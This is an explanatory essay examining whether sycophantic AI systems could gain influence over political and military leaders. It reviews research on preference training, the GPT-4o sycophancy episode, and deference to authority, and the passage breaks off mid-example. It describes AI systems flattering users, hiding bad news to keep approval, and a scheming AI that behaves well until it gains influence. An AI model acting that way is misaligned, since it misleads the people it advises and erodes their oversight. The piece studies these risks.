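# How AI systems that tell leaders what they want to hear could gain influence over them

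## What is the claimed path from an agreeable AI to influence over a leader?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with their users. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system endorses a user's views, plans or self-image and the evidence does not warrant it. Leaders have long had a similar problem with human advisers, because subordinates can win favour by voicing agreement, which researchers call opinion conformity. A leader here is anyone whose own decision binds a state, an army or a large organisation, such as a president, minister, general or chief executive. The worry is that a leader might come to trust an AI system that mostly agrees, in the same way, and then rely on it. Its advice might then decide something important, although nobody planned this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has raised this worry about dictators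 in particular.

In an invented example, a defence minister whose country has a small navy and a disputed strait on its border first asks an AI system about her plan to merge two procurement offices. The system answers that the plan is sound and adds two arguments she had not thought of. Over the following months she asks about a speech, a quarrel with the finance ministry, and the choice of a deputy. Most of the answers endorse what she already meant to do, and a few suggest a small change. They arrive within a minute, at night, when she is alone. Her policy staff object more often and take a week to answer. Her meetings with them get shorter, and some stop happening. Then a patrol boat collides with a foreign trawler in the strait, and she has until morning to decide whether to send a frigate. She has no firm view, and when the system recommends sending it, she does.

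The early part of this story is ordinary. *AI sycophancy*, from the trade publication TechTarget, warns executives about much the same thing. It says that senior people need somewhere private to test an idea, and that an agreeable chatbot can take a chief executive's first preference, supply the supporting arguments and return a polished recommendation. It offers no data to support this. The frigate is a more serious matter, and the dispute is over whether anything connects it to the procurement offices.

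### The five links

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Training rewards agreement. Developers tune models to produce answers that people rate highly, which is called preference training, and people tend to rate agreement highly.
2. Leaders prefer advisers who agree with them, so they pick an agreeable system or go on using one.
3. Agreement raises the system's credibility, meaning the weight a leader gives to an adviser's word when the leader cannot check it.
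4. Credibility turns into dependence: the leader can no longer easily decide, or check advice, without this adviser.
5. Dependence allows the system's output to steer an important decision. Steering means changing what a leader decides, compared with what the leader would have decided without the adviser, in a direction that comes from the adviser.

Any of these could be false. The claim about training holds only if training reliably produces agreement, and if that agreement shows up in the sort of question a minister asks. The evidence for the usual explanation is weaker than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human judgments. People preferred the more agreeable answer only somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6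 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The effect of a preference that small might build up over a long training run, or it might cancel out.

The claim about choice holds only if leaders have some say over which system they use and choose one that agrees with them. The evidence that people prefer agreement is mixed, and it comes from ordinary people rather than leaders. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK three AI advisers to choose from on everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values and then recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. By contrast, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who discussed personal conflicts trusted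 a sycophantic model more than one that did not take their side, and were more inclined to use it again.

The step from agreement to credibility depends most on the leader's psychology. The minister has to treat the system's agreement as a sign of good judgment, when she could equally discount it as flattery. She must also extend her trust from questions where she could judge the answer to questions where she cannot. In the economic models in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services. Agreement is neither of those, so in these models it would lead to credibility only if the leader mistakes it for one of them, or if the system is both useful and agreeable and the leader does not separate the two.

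A minister becomes dependent on an AI when she no longer has capable staff to consult, or when she has lost the habit of working problems through herself. She could trust and rely on it without reaching that point. Park and colleagues distinguish trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its theory, real authority moves towards subordinates when the superior is overloaded, when the matter is urgent and when the subordinate has a reputation. All three conditions are present in the example of the minister's night in the strait. But the theory describes human organisations, which also have checks that would prevent this shift, such as a cabinet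 that must sign off, a legal review or a rival adviser with access.

The last step is steering the decision itself, which requires that the system's advice favor a particular option and that the leader would otherwise have chosen a different one. *Formal and Real Authority* describes a poorly informed principal who rubber-stamps a subordinate's proposal. If the minister does the same with the system's proposal, but her staff would have proposed the same thing, the system has not changed her decision.

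The argument needs every link to hold, so doubts about the links compound. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a one in three chance. Even if a link fails, an AI system could still gain influence in another way. A leader might come to depend on it because its forecasts were excellent rather than because it flattered them, which would be a different worry with different remedies.

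### Praise, agreement and endorsement

Under this definition, whether agreement is sycophantic depends on the evidence. If the merger of the procurement offices was a good plan, an answer calling it good was correct. In their measurements, Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. This is workable for factual claims but much harder for a minister's plans, since reasonable experts disagree about most of them and nobody will know for years who was right. The researchers' scheme has labels for such claims, including "contested" and "unverifiable", which would apply to much of what leaders ask.

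Studies also use "sycophancy" to mean quite different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for a user's existing political views, and failure to question how the user has framed a situation. A finding about one may not apply to the others. The differences between praise, agreement on facts, and endorsement of actions matter most for the argument about leaders.

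*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how positively it rates that position, the user's work or the user. A system can call the minister's speech brilliant and still dispute its figures. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that unwarranted agreement and unwarranted praise correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activity, and that they could turn either up or down without affecting the other. So a developer who removes the compliments, which users notice and mock, may leave the agreement unchanged.

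Sycophancy about facts is the easiest kind to catch. If an AI agrees with a minister that the neighbouring navy has two ships in the strait when it has three, someone can count the ships. Endorsement of a user's actions is harder to check. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspectives and self-image, and they point out that it can occur even while the model rejects what the user literally said. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". No outside fact settles whether that reply was warranted. A leader's questions are mostly about what to do, so the argument depends mainly on this kind of sycophancy, which is also the kind the leader is worst placed to detect.

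A reply can be warm and deferential while arguing for something the user does not believe, so counting how often a system sounds agreeable does not measure how often it agrees with the user. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) treats this gap between perceived and actual alignment with the user as a way for influence to go unrecognised.

### Error, unintended steering and deliberate steering

Suppose that the minister's year ends badly. At least three different things could have gone wrong, and discussions of sycophancy often run them together.

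She may have erred because nobody objected. Any of her staff would have told her that the procurement offices served two branches of the forces with incompatible needs, but she had stopped asking them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the mechanism in ordinary users. When a system chooses its information to fit the user's hypothesis, the user grows more confident but gets no closer to the truth. That can do a great deal of damage in a ministry, but it is not influence by the AI in the sense that matters here, because the merger was her idea throughout. Arguably the system did change the outcome, since her staff would have stopped her without it. This is why the definition of steering also requires the direction to come from the adviser.

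The frigate may be a case of unintended steering, in which the system's recommendation reflects a pattern in its answers that neither its developers nor its users chose and that serves no aim of the system's own. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found such patterns when it gave crisis scenarios to models that are now old and varied the country receiving the advice. The models were most likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or the United Kingdom. When choosing between two options, none of them recommended force to China, India or Russia more than half the time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews later work in which models again differ widely from one another and their answers depend on which state is acting. It also cites an evaluation, built on Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations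 and disfavoured Russia. If the minister's country happens to resemble those that get forceful advice, that resemblance leads to the frigate being sent, and nobody in the story could identify it as the reason.

This evidence is limited because the benchmarks record only what models recommend in written scenarios, and no leader acted on those recommendations. The same 2026 review also cites work in which rewording a prompt, or running it again, changed the decisions that models made. Such random variation can make a single decision worse, but it cancels out over many decisions, unlike a consistent bias, which pushes several ministries in the same direction if they all consult the same model.

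An assistant can even steer a leader toward the leader's own past preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant that stays closely aligned with its user earns trust, which leads to heavy use. Heavy use gives the assistant influence, which then holds the user to the preferences the assistant learned earlier. The paper derives this from a model of users, so it shows how the later steps could fit together but not how often they do.

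An AI can deliberately steer a leader only if it pursues an end. Sobel's theory covers the human version, in which an adviser builds a reputation by behaving reliably and at some point finds it advantageous to exploit it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, illustrated the machine version with an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and some are schemers with their own agendas who behave perfectly until they have the job. The child cannot tell them apart by watching them. The schemer corresponds to a misaligned AI, one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. Such an AI would agree with a leader now in order to gain influence later.

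Cotra's sycophants are harder to classify because they are more ruthless than the everyday meaning of the word suggests. They pursue approval single-mindedly and may lie or cover up bad news to keep it. A system that hid a failing shipbuilding programme from the minister to keep her approval would already be steering her for its own ends, even if it had no further plan for using her trust.

The argument rests mainly on unintended steering because that version assumes least. Deliberate steering requires goals that persist across conversations, some grasp of the system's own situation and patience, and Cotra reports that researchers disagree even about whether advanced models will have long-term goals. Unintended steering requires only that the system's advice leans one way and that the leader defers to it. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, a communication research paper, Du, Xie and colleagues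 (2025) draw the same contrast between human flatterers, who manoeuvre for advantage, and AI sycophancy, which emerges from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. They add that AI sycophancy usually happens in private, with no bystanders to question it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay about whole societies, likewise argues that people could lose control to AI without any coordinated power-seeking on the AI's part. The general claim is therefore not specific to leaders, but the essay relies on economic and political pressures much larger than one minister's habits.

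*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that nobody can yet rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers' intent. Such manipulation would still count here as deliberate steering if the system's behaviour aimed at something, even though the company did not intend it. To the minister, influence with and without such an aim would look the same.

### The puzzle

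An adviser who always agrees seems to change nothing. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has a mathematical model that makes the difficulty exact. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. With probability ε the person acts as the adviser's message directs, and otherwise the person does what they would have done anyway. If d measures how far the advised course departs from that default, the adviser shifts behaviour in any one round by

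ε × d.

Reliance itself moves with use. After each message it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.05 and no fading, twenty exchanges take ε from zero to about 0.64. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature, and nobody has fitted it to a real minister. It does show that a long run of agreement could leave her following the system most of the time. Yet as long as the system recommends what she was going to do, d is zero and so is the product, however large ε has grown.

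The best experiment on actual choices gives the argument little support. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a range of economic and social decisions, then let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people's decisions away from their leanings, bringing the two camps 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also gave users information they lacked. When the experimenters made it more sycophantic, the effect shrank, and users found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The claimed path to influence requires a system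 that is agreeable enough for a leader to rely on, but that can also move her toward a decision she was not already leaning toward.

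## Why do AI systems agree with their users, and do they agree more with powerful ones?

An AI system might endorse a minister's plan because its training made it agreeable to everyone, or because she is a minister. There is good evidence that training can make a model more agreeable in general, although the effect depends on the question and on what the training rewards. The evidence about status is less direct. Models often defer to an expert the user mentions, but they are only slightly more likely to agree with users who claim to be experts themselves.

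### How preference training works

A language model starts as a base model, trained on a very large collection of writing to predict what text comes next. It can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

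People cannot rate every answer that a long training run produces, so developers build a reward model to stand in for them. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer raters would pick. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

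1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 0.5 means that raters would pick A about 62% of the time.

Developers then train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The optimisation strength, β, sets the balance between these two goals, and a larger β pushes the model harder toward high-scoring answers.

AI systems learn to agree with their users from the people who rate their answers during training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that raters may find such an answer more supportive or may share the user's mistake. It also works out the effect of training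 a model on such preferences.

### How a small preference can grow

Take a false claim that a user has made, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before preference training. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward, all correcting answers earn another, and agreement earns Δ more than correction. After training, the probability of agreement is

p′ = p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p).

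Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ), where β is the optimisation strength and Δ is the extra reward for agreeing. Suppose that a base model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, that β is 2, and that Δ is 0.5. The exponent is then 1, so the odds of agreement rise from 0.67 to about 1.81, and the trained model agrees about 64% of the time. If the base model had agreed 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to only about 2.7%.

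Real answers do not fall into two groups with fixed rewards, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over correcting answers, and Z the average over all answers. Agreement then changes by

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller, so the same procedure makes a model less sycophantic when the reward favours correction. The averages are exponential, so strong optimisation gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, and a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model almost always agrees or almost never does.

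This last property matters for leaders because they can face decisions on which a base model is uncertain. A base model assigns a very high probability to Paris being the capital of France, so training can hardly change what it tells a user who thinks otherwise. It is much less certain about whether to merge two procurement offices or send a frigate, so a preference for agreement could change those answers much more. Applying the formula to such decisions is a stretch, because the theory concerns false beliefs and nobody may yet know whether a minister's plan is a mistake.

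The formula also shows when a preference as weak as the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues found could matter. If raters chose agreement 55% of the time and correction 45%, which is close to the largest margin in their data, the reward gap would be about 0.2. With illustrative optimisation strengths of 2 and 10, a model that initially agreed 40% of the time would end up agreeing about 50% and 83% of the time, respectively. At the smallest margin in their data, the same strengths would give about 41% and 47%. The effect on false claims could also be smaller, because the margin was often largest where the user was right.

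Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. A model also agreed with mistaken users more after full preference training than before it.

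The reward favoured the truth on most prompts but favoured agreement on a large minority. The questions were factual, with known answers. Companies' own reward models may behave differently from the public ones.

The same theory suggests a repair, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

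λ = (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the worked example λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the model at 40%. The penalty therefore removes the agreement that training added, but not the agreement that was there before. The paper does not test the penalty, but it cites experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. To use the penalty, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and has to know which of the user's claims are false. That is feasible for quiz questions, but not for most of what a minister asks.

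### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person will tend to favour answers that share their misconceptions. They have not tested this, but the best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product followed a change towards having users judge the answers to their own prompts.

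On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

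OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it required before release measured it. The company relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the new version.

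By Sunday 27 April the company knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from a real product with hundreds of millions of users. But the explanation is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, published within a week, and the company said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. The episode does show that a popular system can become markedly more sycophantic in one update, and that a trial which asks users whether they like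 a model may miss this, since people often like agreement.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a model can also earn a reward for long-term satisfaction by changing what the user wants.

The lesson about raters may be the more important one for a leader. If a ministry tuned its own assistant on the minister's ratings, she would both write the questions and judge the answers, and nobody else's preferences would dilute hers.

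### Training for a warm manner

Developers can make a model more agreeable without any human ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' answers from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, the largest of which was GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

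The warm versions made more mistakes than the originals. The paper's headline figure is an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average across models and tasks was 7.4. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the message expressed sadness, even without a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and neutral, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The extra errors therefore came from warmth, or something close to it, rather than from the additional training itself. Except for one of the smallest, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not notice the extra errors.

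Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn to link warmth with agreement from human writing, in which warm people also tend to soften hard truths. If so, a company that wants a pleasant assistant may get one that agrees with users even if it never rewards agreement. But the five models they tested are now old, and a developer who trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the problem.

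### How much newer models agree

More recent tests suggest that agreement persists but varies widely. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a multiple-choice question, then offered it one more option, always a wrong one, and asked in neutral terms whether it would switch. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched on 7 to 20% of questions, depending on the subject. The average across all seven models tested ranged from 13 to 31%.

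Not all of this is sycophancy, since a person unsure of an answer may reasonably reconsider when someone suggests another. Guo and colleagues therefore first asked the model each question 50 or 100 times to see whether its answer varied. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 14% of the time when its answers had been perfectly consistent and 30% when they had not. The contrast was greatest for Llama 3.3, an older open model, on economics questions, where the figures were 7% and 77%.

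This fits the theory that training increases agreement most where the base model has no firm answer. Both results suggest that models will defer to users most readily on open questions, which leaders often ask. But the test used questions with known answers, so it cannot show how far a model would defer on a matter of strategy.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct one about a fifth of the time on average. Larger models held on to correct answers better but were no better at recovering from their own errors. By contrast, *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found that one commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers when a self-described expert endorsed a wrong answer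 than when nobody did.

AI systems seem to endorse users' conduct more often than they agree with users on facts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, adapted ten personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. GPT 5.1 gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong in 41% of its answers. The rates for the other four models ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Some of these answers may be defensible, since there can be good reasons to disagree with a forum's verdict.

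Another way to measure this, without relying on anyone's verdict, is to describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side, and count how often it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong. Researchers call this moral sycophancy. A system with this tendency would support both the defence minister and the finance minister in their quarrel. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes this measure and reports that results differ between a model's programming interface and its ordinary chat window. Any such score from one may therefore not describe what a leader sees in the other.

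The companies have since replaced the commercial models in these tests. The scores show that sycophancy persisted in the spring of 2026, but they don't measure how agreeable the systems on sale at the end of the year are.

### Does it matter who the user is?

Suppose the minister tells the system who she is and then wrongly states that the neighbouring navy has two ships in the strait. The system might agree with her more readily than with a student who made the same mistake. People often agree more readily with their superiors, and models learn from what people write.

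The closest tests give little support to the idea that AI systems agree more with powerful users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the wrong answer 64% of the time on average. The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert, such as a professor of computer science. This changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. The models' internal activity was also largely the same for all three levels, which suggests that the models hardly distinguished between them.

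Seo and colleagues reached a similar result a year later with newer and larger models. Accuracy varied by at most 2 points whether users called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or not experts at all. They also tested something closer to power by having users warn in one version that they would evaluate the model's response, and say in another that they trusted the AI's expertise. That made at most 2 points of difference too.

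Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models questions from medical licensing exams, each with a hint that someone thought the answer was B, when it was not. The hint had almost no effect when it came from a first-year medical student, but when it came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model. Hints from people of intermediate rank had intermediate effects. Guo and colleagues also found that models were generally more likely to switch when the new option came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. For GPT-5.4, the source mattered mainly when the model had been unsure to begin with.

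Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues. They used recognised professional ranks, while Wang and colleagues used descriptions of skill. They matched the ranks to the subject, whereas Wang and colleagues paired expertise and questions at random, so a machine learning specialist might give an opinion on school biology. Finally, the authority in their prompts was a third person, while users in the earlier study vouched for themselves, which anyone can do.

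The last of these explains the most. A mismatch of subjects cannot be the full explanation, because Seo and colleagues had users claim expertise in the right subject and still found almost no effect. In the same study, a wrong answer attributed to an unnamed expert in the field lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with no opinion, the second-largest effect among the 21 wordings tested. Kumar and Chopra compared the two directly by attributing the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The source had the larger effect in most of their eight models, and in seven it overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers.

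Kumar and Chopra also found signs that deference to sources and deference to users work separately inside a model. They identified one pattern of internal activity associated with trusting a source and another associated with agreeing with a user. In three open models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with false sources by 65 to 80 points but had much less effect on agreement with users. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore leave it just as likely to trust a document.

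Prompt order also accounts for some of the disagreement between the studies. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end raised agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Even the largest increase is too small to explain a fall from 60% to 15%, but it is more than twice the largest effect of expertise in Wang and colleagues' study.

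None of these experiments has a user who is a head of government, a minister or a general. The authorities in them are also people who would know the answer, such as a physician on a medical question. A minister's authority is mostly the right to make decisions, so her rank is weak evidence about how many ships are in the strait. A sensible model would give her rank little weight on that question, and perhaps more on what her government intends to do.

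The results do suggest two ways a leader's status could influence a model that ignores what users claim about themselves. An aide might type the question and mention that the minister believes the neighbour is bluffing. The minister is then a third party with a recognised title, as the physician was. Or the ministry might load its own briefing papers into the system, so that the minister's view reaches the model as an official source. If her staff have already shaped those papers to please her, the system could repeat their flattery without being sycophantic itself. Nobody has tested either route with a real government, but both follow from the pattern in the experiments.

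The way a leader speaks might also matter. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, models gave much less weight to opinions that users stated with little confidence, and leaders may seldom state theirs that way. The wording with the largest effect presented the wrong answer as something that "we" think, which lowered accuracy by 29 points. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites a 2014 hypothesis that people with more power say "we" more often and "I" less. But the effect may not carry over to leaders, because "we" included the model in the experiment, while a minister who says "we" usually means her government. Seo and colleagues also caution that the model may have taken its task to be continuing a scene in which it already held that opinion.

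### Memory and long conversations

Most of these tests consist of one or two messages from a stranger, but the minister has used her system for a year, and it may have stored a profile of her. To study the effect of such a history, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask, about 90 queries each. They then gave five models the ten personal conflicts, sometimes with no history, sometimes with a student's full conversations, and sometimes with a short profile that a model had written from those conversations.

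The profiles had the largest effects. They raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points in the same models. In Llama 4 Scout, however, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points and the profiles did not change it significantly. Neither changed the rate significantly in GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models.

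A summary mattered more than the full record behind it, probably because each profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the history itself. If they are right, companies could correct much of the problem by changing how a system uses its memory. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that an increase is not inevitable.

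The length of the history had some effect by itself. When the researchers filled it with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But two weeks of a student's questions can't show how a minister's questions over a year would affect agreement. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported cases in which memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

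Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain American policy issues, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own political views. A student's history brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer the student's politics from it, and ratings then rose by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. Most students had to reveal their views through what they asked, but a well-known politician's speeches, interviews and voting records are probably in the model's training data already. A system that can identify the politician it is talking to might therefore slant its explanations from the first message, although the experiment included no public figures.

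## Do leaders choose advisers who agree with them?

A system that slants its answers towards a minister's views can influence her only if she chooses it, or at least keeps using it. A ruler can end up surrounded by yes-men without having looked for any, although popular accounts of power, in which yes-men are common, assume that rulers want them. She may have appointed people because they agreed with her, but she may instead have appointed capable people who learned to agree because she controls their careers. Or her advisers may speak frankly while she gives more weight to the parts she welcomes.

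If leaders select for agreement, they will tend to pick an agreeable AI system over a blunt one. If human advisers agree to protect their careers, their behaviour is little evidence of which system a leader would choose. A leader who gives too much weight to welcome news will misread even a frank system. The evidence concerns human advisers, and most of it comes from company executives and officials rather than heads of government.

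### Loyalty and competence

The best-known theory of how autocrats choose advisers is about the risk of betrayal, not whether advisers agree with them. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler who needs an able aide, or vizier, for protection against enemies. An enemy may try to win the aide over, and the aide must judge whether the plot would succeed, because joining a failed plot is disastrous. A competent aide judges this better, and is therefore more likely to change sides when doing so would bring the ruler down. A ruler in a weak position responds by hiring someone less competent.

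An example with invented numbers shows why a weak ruler has more to fear from an aide who judges plots well. Suppose an aide who joins a plot loses three times as much if it fails as he gains if it succeeds. He will join only if he thinks its chance of success is above 75%. Under a weak ruler, half of plots would succeed. If the aide judges plots correctly 80% of the time, one that looks promising to him has an 80% chance of success, so he joins. If he is right only 70% of the time, that chance is 70%, so he stays loyal. Under a strong ruler, only a fifth of plots would succeed. A plot that looks promising to an aide who is right 80% of the time then has only a 50% chance, so he stays loyal too. The strong ruler can safely hire an aide who is right up to about 92% of the time, but the weak ruler's limit is 75%.

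*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's two creators, calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work and is often impractical for precise forecasts. In a more recent model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives the ruler more to lose, so loyalty matters even more and competence less. They connect this to disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model in which the aide may try to take the ruler's place. In this model, rulers generally avoid both the least and the most competent candidates, and more competent rulers accept more competent aides. Some rulers can find nobody safe to recruit. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin,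 who had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule.

None of these models includes a ruler who likes agreement. A loyal aide can tell the ruler that a plan is foolish, and a traitor has good reason to praise it. The models explain why an autocrat might end up with mediocre advisers, who may fail to notice a mistake, but not why he would choose people for their flattery.

The models suggest that a ruler might not sacrifice competence for loyalty if his adviser were an AI system, although the papers do not draw this conclusion. In the models, he gives up competence only because a competent aide might betray him. If he believes that an AI system has no ambitions and that his enemies cannot bribe it, he may think he no longer has to choose between the two. He can then take the most capable adviser available, and someone in Amin's position would have the most to gain. Such a ruler would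 accept the system because he thought it both able and loyal, so it would not have to flatter him.

A ruler who trusts an AI system because it seems to have no ambitions could be wrong in two ways. A misaligned AI might have goals of its own but show no sign of them, and he would trust it just as readily. Even if the system has no ambitions, its developer or the technicians who run it might. A ruler who worries about his vizier would probably worry about a foreign technology company too, and he might insist on a domestic system or refuse to use one for anything sensitive. Nobody has tested how autocrats weigh these risks.

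### When a like-minded adviser is the better choice

Several theories show that a leader who prefers advisers with her own outlook could be choosing sensibly rather than protecting her vanity. In a 1985 article in the *Journal of Politics*, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek advice that leans her way, even when it is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear than other advice.

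An invented case shows how this can be true. A minister thinks there is a 70% chance that merging the procurement offices is a good idea, and she would regret a bad merger as much as a missed good one. She can ask one of two advisers. The enthusiast endorses every good plan and half of the bad ones, while the sceptic rejects every bad plan and half of the good ones.

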